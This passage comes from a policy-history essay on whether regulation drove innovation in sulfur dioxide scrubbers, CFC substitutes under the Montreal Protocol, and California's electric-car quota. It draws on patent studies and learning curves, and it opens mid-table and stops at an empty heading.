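| 1971 | New coal plants | Emit no more than 1.2 pounds |
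| 1979 | New coal plants | Remove 90% and emit no more than 1.2 pounds, or remove 70% and emit no more than 0.6 pounds |
| 1990 | 263 high-emitting units from 1995, over 2,000 from 2000 | Hold a tradable allowance for each ton emitted |

The 1971 limit was about 75% below what the average plant emitted. It was a performance standard, so a company could meet it with a scrubber or by burning coal naturally low in sulfur. The law required the EPA to base the standard on adequately demonstrated technology, and power companies sued, arguing that scrubbers did not qualify. The EPA then increased its research spending to prove that scrubbers worked, and that spending peaked in 1975. The mandate therefore led to public research spending that might not have happened otherwise.

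States created most of the early market. Between 1973 and 1976, 72% of new scrubbers were installed at existing plants, even though adding one to an old plant cost 25 to 30% more than building one into a new plant. Only about a tenth of the new coal boilers that started up in those years had scrubbers.

In 1977 Congress told the EPA to require new plants to remove a set percentage of their sulfur dioxide, whatever coal they burned. Environmentalists supported the requirement because they wanted cleaner plants, and eastern coal producers because they wanted to stop power companies from switching to low-sulfur western coal. EPA officials considered a flat limit of 0.55 pounds, which would have allowed cheaper, partial scrubbing. The National Coal Association warned that this limit would rule out at least three-quarters of the coal from Ohio, Illinois and Indiana, and the Senate majority leader,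 Robert Byrd, came from coal-producing West Virginia. In June 1979 the agency settled on the sliding scale in the table, after its modeling showed that dry scrubbers could meet the 70% requirement cheaply.

The law did not let the EPA prescribe a device, so the 1979 rule was formally a performance standard. But no new coal plant could meet it without a scrubber, so in practice it worked much like a technology standard. About 60% of the coal boilers that started up between 1977 and 1989 had scrubbers.

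The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments dropped the percentage requirement and, starting in 2000, capped total emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell its spare allowances to one that emitted more.

### Patents, suppliers and public research

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell tested whether scrubber innovation followed regulation or research funding. They searched patent classes recommended by the US patent examiner for this field and found 2,681 relevant patents granted between 1887 and 1997. Inventors filed no more than four a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterward. The federal government had been paying for research on sulfur dioxide since 1955, and power stations in London had used scrubbers as early as 1926, but neither the funding nor the London example had been enough to interest American companies.

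The researchers also built a more selective set of 1,237 patents by searching titles and abstracts from 1975 onward. Filings peaked in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992, close to changes in the law or attempts to change it. The 1988 peak followed a failed acid rain bill, and experts told the researchers that inventors had expected stricter rules.

The researchers then used regression to measure how much of the yearly variation in patents was associated with regulatory events. They counted each event as active in the years when they thought inventors would be responding to it. In the broader set of patents, regulatory events explained 39% of the variation, while public research spending explained 4%. In the selective set, regulatory events explained 64%.

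Even that comparison has problems. The researchers chose when each event switched on and off, so regulation could fit the data more easily than a plain series of spending figures could. Patents are also a poor measure of what public research contributed, because much of it produced shared knowledge. In 1972 the EPA paid for three test scrubbers at the Shawnee power plant, owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority. Taylor and colleagues consider this facility key to the scrubbers now in use around the world. From 1973 the EPA also funded a regular conference where power companies, suppliers and researchers compared results. The statistics show that funding alone produced few patents, but we can't conclude from them that regulation would have worked as well without it.

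The number of American suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Most earned less than the average large industrial company, and they did not spend heavily on research. The four that specialized in air-pollution equipment each spent about $0.8 million to $4.2 million a year on it in the late 1970s. Taylor cites a 1977 National Research Council study that criticized the EPA's legal mandates for giving companies too little reason to do their own research, which left the government to do it.

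Practice also lowered the cost of running scrubbers. Taylor and colleagues examined 88 American plants that had operated wet limestone scrubbers for at least twelve years. Each time the total electricity generated with these scrubbers doubled, the cost of operation, maintenance and supervision fell by 17%. In the late 1970s, boiler operators usually ran the scrubber as well, but by the 1980s many companies had hired chemical engineers or trained specialist operators. Such savings depend on experience running scrubbers, so research alone could not have produced them.

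Taylor and colleagues use this history to argue against "RD&D and wait", in which a government funds research, development and demonstration but requires nothing until the technology matures. They expect improvements under such a policy to be slow or to depend on innovation in other countries. They recommend combining public research with a strict standard.

Germany is a partial counterexample. In 1983 it ordered scrubbers for all its large existing coal plants, and within four years companies had installed them on 35,000 megawatts of capacity, a third of it using technology licensed from American firms. Germany benefited from waiting, but only because Japan and the United States had already required power companies to act. Acid rain damaged Germany's forests while it waited.

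### The learning curve

Engineers often describe falling costs with a learning curve, which relates the cost of a technology to how much of it people have already built. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, use the standard formula:

y = a·x^(−b)

Here y is the cost of the next unit, x is the total capacity installed so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast costs fall. When x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the percentage by which the cost falls at each doubling.

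They estimated the cost of building the same scrubber at different dates: one that removes 90% of the sulfur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulfur coal. In 1976 it cost $254 per kilowatt of plant capacity, in 1997 dollars, or $127 million for the whole plant. They found a learning rate of 11%, so each doubling of world capacity multiplied the cost by 0.89. That gives $226 after one doubling and $201 after two. To find how many doublings (n) halve the cost:

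0.89^n = 0.5, so n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.89) ≈ 5.9

After six doublings, when capacity is 64 times as large, the cost is about $126 per kilowatt. Each doubling takes more plants than the last. Going from 1 to 2 gigawatts takes two or three large power plants, but going from 50 to 100 takes dozens. If the curve describes cause and effect, the first plants a mandate adds lower later costs far more than the same number added to a mature industry.

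There are several reasons to doubt that it does. The curve rests on only a handful of cost studies and explains 79% of the variation among them. Public research continued and materials improved while capacity grew, so the correlation cannot show how much of the saving came from building scrubbers. The studies also measured the price a power company would pay, not the supplier's cost. Sixteen suppliers were competing, so prices could have fallen because suppliers accepted lower profits. Rubin and colleagues looked at the engineering changes, such as simpler towers and better control of the chemistry, and concluded that innovation was the main cause. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't make the 11% figure more precise.

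The learning curve's starting date matters even more. IEA GHG's *Estimating the Future Trends in the Cost of CO2 Capture Technologies* (2006), produced for an International Energy Agency research program, includes estimates from before 1976. Costs rose considerably between the late 1960s and the first years of commercial use. With little data on corrosion, suppliers and analysts had assumed that cheap materials would survive inside a scrubber. Their early forecasts were therefore too low, whereas the carmakers had exaggerated the cost of compliance. A learning curve that begins in 1976 leaves out this increase, so it makes the mandate look better than a comparison with the original forecasts would.

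Scrubbers were not unusual in becoming more expensive at first. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2007), in *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants*, found an early rise in cost for four of the seven technologies they studied and had no early data for the other three.

IEA GHG blames the slow initial improvement in scrubbers partly on the rules, which led power companies to install many first-generation units in a hurry, with little time to learn from one before ordering the next. This is an argument for starting a mandate with a limited number of plants, as the EPA had done with catalytic converters by using California as the trial market.

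The learning curve understates the progress in one respect. It tracks the cost of removing 90% of the sulfur dioxide, but newer scrubbers also remove more of the gas and break down less often. By the late 1980s, the scrubber accounted for 1% or less of the time lost to breakdowns and maintenance at 70% of the installations in one survey.

### Did the mandate make scrubbers cleaner or only cheaper?

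Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, studied what scrubber patents improved. Under the mandate, a company that had to remove 90% of its sulfur dioxide gained nothing by removing 95%, but it gained from a scrubber that cost less to run. Under the trading system, it could also sell an allowance for each extra ton it removed. Popp therefore expected patents from the mandate years to cut costs, and patents from the 1990s to cut costs, raise removal rates, or both.

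To test this, Popp combined patents with data on American scrubbers installed from the early 1970s to 1997. The measure of the knowledge available in year t was a weighted sum of all earlier patents:

K(t) = Σ e^(−0.1s) · (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1))) · patents granted s years earlier

A patent's influence falls as it becomes obsolete and rises as other companies learn about it. With the two effects combined, its influence peaks after about four years.

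Patents from before 1990 had almost no effect on the share of sulfur dioxide that new scrubbers removed. In the 1990s, a typical year's patents raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points. Patents from both periods cut operating costs. Four years after it was granted, the average pre-1990 patent saved a plant $4,077 a year and the average 1990s patent saved $6,445, compared with average operating costs of about $3 million.

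This seems to conflict with the engineering data. Taylor and colleagues report that the best wet scrubbers could remove 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989, and that most of the improvement in cost and performance came before the 1990 law. The most likely explanation is that they describe what suppliers could build, while Popp measures what power companies bought. Of the scrubbers Popp counted under the 1979 rule, 44% removed exactly 90%, and only 17% removed more. Of those installed in the 1990s outside the earlier federal rules, 73% removed at least 95%. The mandate may have produced better scrubbers that few American companies had a reason to buy until they could sell allowances.

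Popp considered a version of this explanation and found little support for it. If earlier inventions had only lacked buyers, they should have raised removal rates once trading began. Popp therefore reran the analysis with patents taking about 17 years to reach their full effect, so that those from the late 1970s would matter most in the mid-1990s, but the patents still had almost no effect.

This test is not conclusive. The post-1990 group had only 26 scrubbers, and the measure of 1990s knowledge started at zero in 1990 and grew as patents accumulated. The measure could therefore reflect other changes during those years, including a greater willingness to buy existing equipment. Some of the earlier progress also came from test facilities and operators' experience, which patent counts miss. Popp provides strong evidence that the fixed percentage gave companies no reason to exceed it, but weaker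 evidence about when engineers learned how to exceed it.

### Mandates or tradable permits

Patenting did not rise after 1990, although economists usually expect tradable permits to encourage more innovation than fixed standards. They expect this because a permit system rewards every ton of emissions a company avoids. Popp concludes that trading changed the kind of innovation instead of increasing its amount. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the history does not show that trading encourages innovation more than fixed standards do. They cite the law professor David Driesen, who argues that permits encourage some plants to do more than a standard would require but let others do less.

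Driesen's argument leaves out the fact that a plant buying permits still pays for every ton it emits, so it would save money if it had a better way to cut emissions. Supporters of trading can also argue that trading began too late for a fair test, since scrubbers were already mature.

Permit prices also affected demand for scrubbers. Analysts had expected permits to cost $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase, but the price fell to around $100, partly because railroad deregulation had made western low-sulfur coal cheaper to ship. In 1995, power companies made about 55% of their emissions cuts by switching fuels and 45% with scrubbers. This was good for electricity customers, since a permit system is meant to cut emissions as cheaply as possible, with or without an invention, but suppliers sold fewer scrubbers than they had expected.

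### Old plants and the end of the market for dry scrubbers

The 1979 rule applied only to new plants and to old ones that companies substantially modified. Because it made new plants more expensive, companies had a reason to keep old ones running and to avoid modifications large enough to bring them under the rule. Some also gambled that the EPA would not enforce the rule. American scrubber sales declined after 1983, partly because power companies were building fewer coal plants. The rule also contributed, because its exemption for old plants let many of the dirtiest ones continue without scrubbers and reduced the number of companies with a reason to look for cheaper scrubbers.

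During the 1980s, suppliers expected Congress to close this gap by requiring inexpensive scrubbers on old plants. They worked on dry scrubbers and on a related method that blows powdered lime or limestone straight into the boiler or exhaust. The EPA shifted its own research toward these methods too.

The 1990 law regulated the old plants through emission allowances, which ended the prospect of a large market for dry scrubbers. A company with ten plants no longer had to make a moderate cut at each one. It could burn low-sulfur coal at most of them and install a wet scrubber at one or two, where removing 95% of the sulfur dioxide would free many allowances. Dry scrubbers cost more than changing fuel and removed less than wet scrubbers, so few companies wanted them.

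The 1979 rule had already reduced the market for coal cleaning, which removes less than 30% of the sulfur before burning. Patents for it fell steeply once cleaned coal alone could no longer meet the standard for new plants. Dry scrubbers, by contrast, could have met the requirements that suppliers expected, but they lost their market because Congress chose a different kind of rule.

Taylor and colleagues suggest reviewing standards at fixed intervals, perhaps every five years, and tightening them as technology improves. This would address the problem Popp found, that a fixed removal percentage gives companies no reason to exceed it. But it could encourage regulatory hold-up, because a power company that demonstrates 95% removal may soon have to achieve it everywhere.

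## The Montreal Protocol and substitutes for CFCs

Regulatory hold-up was less of a problem with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Governments repeatedly tightened the limits on CFCs as substitutes improved, yet the largest producer supported them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required a cut of one half and later a complete phase-out. Scholars disagree about whether the treaty led companies to develop substitutes or whether companies accepted the treaty because they already had them.

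### Why CFCs were harmful and hard to replace

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn or corrode metal, and they have very low toxicity. General Motors researchers identified them as refrigerants in 1928, when the alternatives were toxic or flammable, and the chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites industry estimates that American businesses used CFCs to produce $28 billion worth of goods and services a year. Installed equipment that depended on them was worth more than $135 billion.

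The stability that made CFCs useful also made them dangerous. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about a century in the atmosphere, long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The remaining ozone lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported an "ozone hole" over Antarctica.

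CFCs were easiest to replace in aerosols because pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and hydrocarbon propellants were cheap, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Replacing them in refrigeration was much harder. Chemists knew that they should replace chlorine with hydrogen. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon that does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon with no chlorine. But each change could make the chemical more toxic or limit its uses. A new refrigerant also needed years of safety tests, a factory, and often redesigned cooling equipment.

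### How the treaty worked

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Protocol. The table gives the main deadlines for industrialized countries. Halons are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

| Year | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Cut production of five CFCs to half of 1986 levels over about ten years, and freeze halons in 1992 |
| 1990 | End CFC production by 2000, and add two solvents to the list |
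| 1992 | End CFCs by 1996, halons by 1994 and HCFCs by 2030 |
| 1995 | End HCFCs by 2020, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment |
| 2007 | Phase out HCFCs faster |
| 2016 | Phase down HFCs |

The original terms soon looked too weak. The EPA had projected that they would limit ozone loss to 1.9% by 2075, compared with at least 50% without controls. But in March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that average ozone levels over much of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%.

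To decide how fast to tighten the limits, governments relied on panels of experts in science, environmental effects, technology and economics. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the technology panel recruited engineers from industry and the military, mainly from organizations already trying to stop using the chemicals. In the American car-emissions case, by contrast, the EPA had depended on data from companies asking for a delay. In 1989 the technology panel concluded that countries could cut the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Two years later it found that they could eliminate almost all use between 1995 and 1997, and governments then chose 1996.

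Exemptions for essential uses made a total ban easier to accept, since some products, such as asthma inhalers, had no immediate replacement. But companies that had been slow to switch could also lobby for them. American carmakers sought an exemption because 140 million cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs for servicing and DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994. In response, the government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

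The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and threatened to ban imports of products made with CFCs from those countries. This left a country with little to gain by staying out and taking over the CFC business. From 1990 a fund paid the agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. These countries had argued that the industrialized world, which consumed more than 80% of CFCs, had caused the problem. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

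### DuPont stops and restarts its research

DuPont had about a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. It wrote in a September 1986 statement that it had begun looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and had published its findings in 1980. Several compounds met its environmental and safety criteria and had the right physical properties for some but not all uses of CFCs. But neither customers nor regulators had given companies a reason to sell them or redesign equipment. DuPont thought it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

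Falkner reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent about $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on uses of CFCs other than aerosols, but the industry organized against them, and the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, had little interest in new regulation. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont then withdrew its funding. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

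DuPont revived the program in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole had made regulation likely again. It committed more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading replacement for CFC-12, before 1993. A year later DuPont said production would start by the end of 1990.

This history comes unusually close to showing what would have happened without a mandate. The same company studied the same family of chemicals, stopped when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed when the threat returned. The scientific evidence weakened and strengthened at about the same times, so regulation was not the only influence. But even a company convinced by the science would have struggled to sell a refrigerant that cost several times as much as the one its customers already used.

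### Dugoua's test of what the treaty caused

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed the treaty had pushed industry in directions it had recently considered impossible. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, the economist Dugoua (2025) tested these claims with patents and scientific articles. The figures below come from Dugoua's accepted manuscript (2023).

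Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. A computer program collected all their English names (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) and searched the summaries of 2.6 million US patents and the text of 1.8 million articles. It found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules.

A simple rise after 1987 could have reflected a general boom in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a group that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry used these chemicals in many of the same ways, but they had no connection to ozone. From 171 of them, Dugoua selected the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

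effect = (change in substitutes after 1987) − (change in comparison chemicals after 1987)

If patents on the average substitute rose by 22 a year and those on the average comparison chemical rose by 1, the estimated effect would be 21. The full model also adjusted for the documents' topics, in case interest had shifted toward particular industrial uses.

One objection to this method is that it counts a patent naming five substitutes five times. Dugoua therefore repeated the analysis with all 14 substitutes combined, counting each document once. This time, Dugoua compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match their combined record up to 1985.

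| Estimated yearly increase | Average for each substitute | All 14 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, 1988–92 | 21 (almost 400%) | 84 (about 135%) |
| Articles, 1988–95 | 13 (576%) | 49 (177%) |

The lower figures are safer to rely on because they avoid the double counting, and by those figures patents still more than doubled. With both methods, the effect on patents is clear from 1989, two years after the treaty.

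Monthly data show that patenting of substitutes rose gradually after the treaty created a market for them. If companies had developed the substitutes earlier and kept them secret, they should have rushed to patent them before a competitor did. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its rival Allied filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. But they filed most of their patents after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents.

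Dugoua also considered whether companies were responding to consumers alarmed by the ozone hole, but patents rose sharply even for most of the substitutes used only in products that consumers rarely see, such as industrial chillers. Public research money did not explain the increase either, so this was demand-pull with very little technology-push. Dugoua knew of no grant program for developing substitutes, and in 1989 the EPA was spending only $441,100 on nine projects to conserve or avoid the chemicals.

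The study cannot separate the treaty's effects from those of other events that affected CFCs at the time. Its estimates include the effects of the stricter 1990 terms and the US law that put them into force. The March 1988 report on ozone loss came six months after the signing and would have made companies expect stricter rules even without a treaty. DuPont had also restarted its research a year before the treaty. The evidence therefore supports the claim that regulation, and the expectation of more of it, caused most of the increase, but it is weaker evidence for the effect of the 1987 agreement alone.

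The dispute over whether substitutes already existed is partly about what counts as a substitute. Patents on HCFCs and HFCs date back to the 1930s, and factories were making HCFC-22 on a large scale. Companies could also achieve much of the first 50% cut, agreed in 1987, by recycling CFCs, wasting less and replacing them in aerosols. But a complete phase-out needed chemicals that nobody had yet made cheaply, tested fully or used in ordinary refrigerators. The 1987 target was therefore only mildly technology-forcing, while the later phase-out fits even the National Research Council's narrower definition of the term.

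### Starting with a modest target

Dugoua thinks the modest first target made the later ones possible. Economists had argued that countries join environmental treaties only when cutting pollution is cheap, in which case the treaty achieves little that they would not have done anyway. An earlier version of the study, Dugoua (2021), answers with a simple model in which each round of cuts lowers the cost of the next:

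c(t) = c(t−1) · (1 − r)^q(t−1)

Here c is the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution, q is the amount cut in the previous period, and r is the share by which each unit cut reduces later costs. If r is 1% and countries cut 50 units, c in the next period is 0.99^50, or about 61%, of what it was. A target that was too expensive for governments to accept in 1987 might then be affordable in 1990.

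The model assumes that cuts lead to innovation, so it does not prove that they do. But it fits the order of events, and it offers an alternative to what Congress did with cars, which was to set a very strict limit and then spend years postponing it. The first step still has to be binding, because companies had little reason to develop substitutes to meet a voluntary target that their competitors could ignore.

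### How producers shaped the treaty

Maxwell and Briscoe give commercial interest a much larger role. After the American aerosol ban, factories could make more CFCs than customers wanted, and prices after inflation did not rise for more than a decade. American producers also lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. The substitutes would be more profitable because they were difficult to make, so few companies could compete. Producers expected to charge five to ten times as much for them, but only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs everywhere.

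In Maxwell and Briscoe's account, this led to an alliance of "the green and the greedy". It also explains why DuPont did not engage in regulatory hold-up, since the company could sell its substitutes to everyone a stricter rule affected. In March 1988, soon after the new report on ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

Commercial interest explains DuPont's support for regulation better than it explains the development of substitutes. DuPont could have made the same calculation in 1981, but it dropped its research on substitutes because it expected no regulation. In the negotiations, it supported regulation but preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the EPA's ten. Congress later taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand.

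Falkner objects to describing the treaty simply as technology-forcing. Governments relied on companies to tell them what was possible, which gave the companies what Falkner calls "technological power". In 1990 the European Community wanted to end CFC production by 1997, and the German producer Hoechst was ready to stop early. The United States wanted a deadline of 2000, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible. The negotiators chose 2000. Producers had also invested in HCFCs, so they persuaded governments to allow those chemicals for decades.

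Companies under the same treaty also moved away from CFCs at very different speeds. Electronics firms gave them up within a few years, while CFC use in refrigeration and air conditioning rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. Falkner attributes much of the difference to refrigerator makers' close ties with the chemical companies, whose substitutes they waited for. This is good evidence that companies influenced the pace and the choice of technology, but it doesn't show that they would have replaced CFCs without a treaty, nor does Falkner claim this.

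Cooperation between producers also helped. Thirteen of them set up joint programs in 1987 and 1988 to test the substitutes' toxicity and environmental effects, while still competing to manufacture them. American carmakers' antitrust settlement had prevented them from sharing technical data on emission controls in this way.

### Forecast and actual costs

When producers gave up their research on substitutes around 1981, they estimated that these would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. In 1987 a team of experts convened by the EPA put the cost at three to five times the price of CFCs, which was $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram. But CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products. If a refrigerator contained one kilogram of CFCs at $1.50, a substitute at five times the price would add $6. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the high price of substitutes was not a major obstacle, at least where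 companies could use them without changing their equipment.

The forecasts were also misleading because they assumed users would replace one chemical with a similar one. European aerosol makers first looked to HCFC-22, then switched to hydrocarbons, which required new equipment but were cheaper to buy. Electronics companies had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, and chemical companies had expected it to be the hardest CFC to replace. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients. Other companies cleaned circuit boards with water or changed the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

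The US military, the largest buyer of electronics, had hindered the adoption of substitutes by requiring suppliers to use CFC solvents, which was in effect a technology standard. The EPA worked with the Defense Department to revise those specifications.

Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to other fluorinated chemicals. The rest had moved to different technology, contained the chemicals better or disappeared. Several of these researchers helped run the treaty, so they have reason to present it favorably, but their estimate fits what happened in aerosols and electronics. It shows why the price of the nearest substitute was a poor guide to the total cost of the phase-out. It doesn't measure that cost, which included product redesign for companies and higher servicing costs for owners of older air conditioners.

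### Substitutes that caused new harm

The rush to replace CFCs left little time to check the substitutes. The General Accounting Office found in 1989 that companies could sell most of the leading substitutes without an EPA safety review, and that the EPA was relying on companies to volunteer their test results. The EPA later required companies to seek approval for each use of each substitute.

HCFCs still damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs. Environmental groups wanted to restrict HCFCs quickly. DuPont answered that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment in HCFCs, and that users would then keep their CFCs for longer. Governments compromised by allowing HCFCs until a fixed date. But cooling equipment can last for decades, so companies that had adopted HCFCs then needed more time to service the equipment they had sold.

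HFCs do not contain chlorine, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. This problem was partly foreseeable, since a scientist had warned in 1975 that CFCs warm the planet, and DuPont discussed the problem in its 1986 statement. But the treaty's original limits dealt only with damage to ozone, so a company could comply by switching to a chemical that harmed the climate. Airbag makers had similarly designed for a crash test that did not measure the danger to children.

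Hydrocarbons, which do not harm ozone and have little effect on the climate, were a better option than HFCs for some uses. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace arranged for a struggling East German manufacturer to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. By 1996 such refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a. A 2005 scientific assessment found that companies were using HFCs in some applications where environmentally better alternatives were available. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, governments amended the Protocol to phase down HFCs as well.

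Even so, the imperfect substitutes were far better than CFCs. Kilogram for kilogram, CFC-12 warms the climate about 10,200 times as much as carbon dioxide, and HCFC-22 about 1,750 times as much. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the Protocol was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the reduction target for the first period of the Kyoto climate treaty. Waiting for a harmless substitute before restricting CFCs would have done more damage to both the climate and the ozone layer.

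## Three mandates that missed their targets: electric cars, cellulosic fuel and clean diesel

DuPont and its rivals knew which molecules might replace CFCs before governments restricted CFCs. California had less reason for confidence when it ordered carmakers to sell electric cars in September 1990, and Congress had even less in 2007, when it ordered oil refiners to buy fuel made from grass and farm waste, which nobody yet produced commercially. Both mandates missed their targets by a wide margin. Limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars appeared to succeed until road tests exposed Volkswagen, which had programmed its cars to recognize the official test.

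### California's electric-car quota

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of each major carmaker's new cars in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, note that this quota was formally a performance standard. But only battery cars could meet it, so in practice it worked much like a technology standard.

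General Motors had shown a promising electric prototype, but good batteries did not exist. *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* describes a federal study of ordinary lead-acid batteries that an expert cited at the 1990 hearings. According to the study, owners would have to replace the battery pack every fifteen months, at $3,000 to $4,000 each time. Over ten years, seven replacements would cost $21,000 to $28,000, more than the price of a typical new car at the time.

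CARB had promised to review the rule every two years. In 1995 its panel of battery experts found that the batteries available by 1998 would not give cars the range or price that buyers wanted, and that better types were about 15 years away. That estimate was roughly right for lithium-ion batteries but too pessimistic for nickel-metal-hydride ones, which Toyota put in its Prius hybrid in 1997.

In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% quota for 2003, as CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB* announced. In return, seven carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and continue battery research. The Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars* attributes the retreat to intense industry pressure. The panel's findings also gave the board a technical reason, so it is hard to say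 which mattered more.

More retreats followed. The table draws on CARB's fact sheet *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) and Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% from 1998, 5% from 2001, 10% from 2003 |
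| 1996 | No quota until 2003, then 10% |
| 1998 | Extremely clean gasoline cars earn partial credit |
| 2001 | Pure zero-emission share for 2003 halved to 2%, with hybrids earning credit |
| 2022 | 35% of 2026 models, rising to 100% of 2035 models |
| 2025 | Congress revokes federal permission for the 2022 rule |

About 2,300 electric vehicles were on California's roads under the 1996 agreement when CARB voted to keep the 2003 requirement, according to its *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*.

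### What the quota produced anyway

Inventors responded to the quota long before buyers could. Burke, Kurani and Kenney (2000), in *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate*, searched US patents for the phrase "electric vehicle". The number granted each year fell from 20 in 1980 to six in 1991, then rose by about 20 a year from 1992 to 1998. Patents overall grew steadily throughout the period, so a general boom in patenting does not explain the jump. The number of electric vehicle patents dropped sharply in 1999, after regulators first relaxed the quota, but a single year is weak evidence.

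The federal government had also funded electric-car research in the early 1980s, but it produced few patents. Burke and colleagues take this as evidence that the quota did what research money alone had not. But federal spending on programs related to electric vehicles also rose, from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000, and carmakers and the government formed joint research groups that spent about $2 billion. If the quota prompted that spending, it deserves some credit for the results, but patent counts cannot separate the effect of the quota from that of the money. Vergis and Mehta also point to influences outside California, including Japanese government support and a French plan for 100,000 electric cars at around the same time. Sierzchula and Nemet (2015), in *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, studied 21 carmakers and concluded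 that patents are a useful guide to such policies only when researchers look at the industry worldwide.

The quota may have had its largest effect on gasoline cars. CARB calculated that the power stations charging an electric car in Los Angeles would emit 0.02 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile driven, a twentieth of the limit that Congress had originally set for 1976. Carmakers set out to build a gasoline car that clean, reasoning that little case for electric cars would then remain. By 2010 they had sold more than a million very clean gasoline and hybrid cars that earned partial credit in California. CARB had also tightened its limits on gasoline cars in the same 1990 program, so Burke and colleagues are too confident when they conclude that these cars would probably not have appeared in the 1990s without the quota. But the threat of a costlier alternative clearly gave carmakers an extra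 reason to improve the cars they already made, much as the four imperfect devices had in 1964.

The case that the quota created the modern electric car is weaker. Battery developers told the 1995 panel that the quota had been crucial in attracting investors. But lithium-ion batteries first became cheap and reliable in camcorders, phones and laptops, and Tesla's first car ran on thousands of laptop-style cells. California's quota probably sped up progress in motors, power electronics and hybrids more than in lithium-ion batteries, which eventually mattered most.

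The retreats also hurt some companies, which had invested too much because they expected the rule to last, as GM had with airbags. Researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California fault CARB for tying its goals to a single advanced technology and overestimating how soon it would be ready. They say the major changes that followed left companies unsure of future demand. A former GM emissions director argued that hybrids would have been the more logical first step. A quota that counted hybrids from the start might have needed fewer revisions.

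### The quota in 2026

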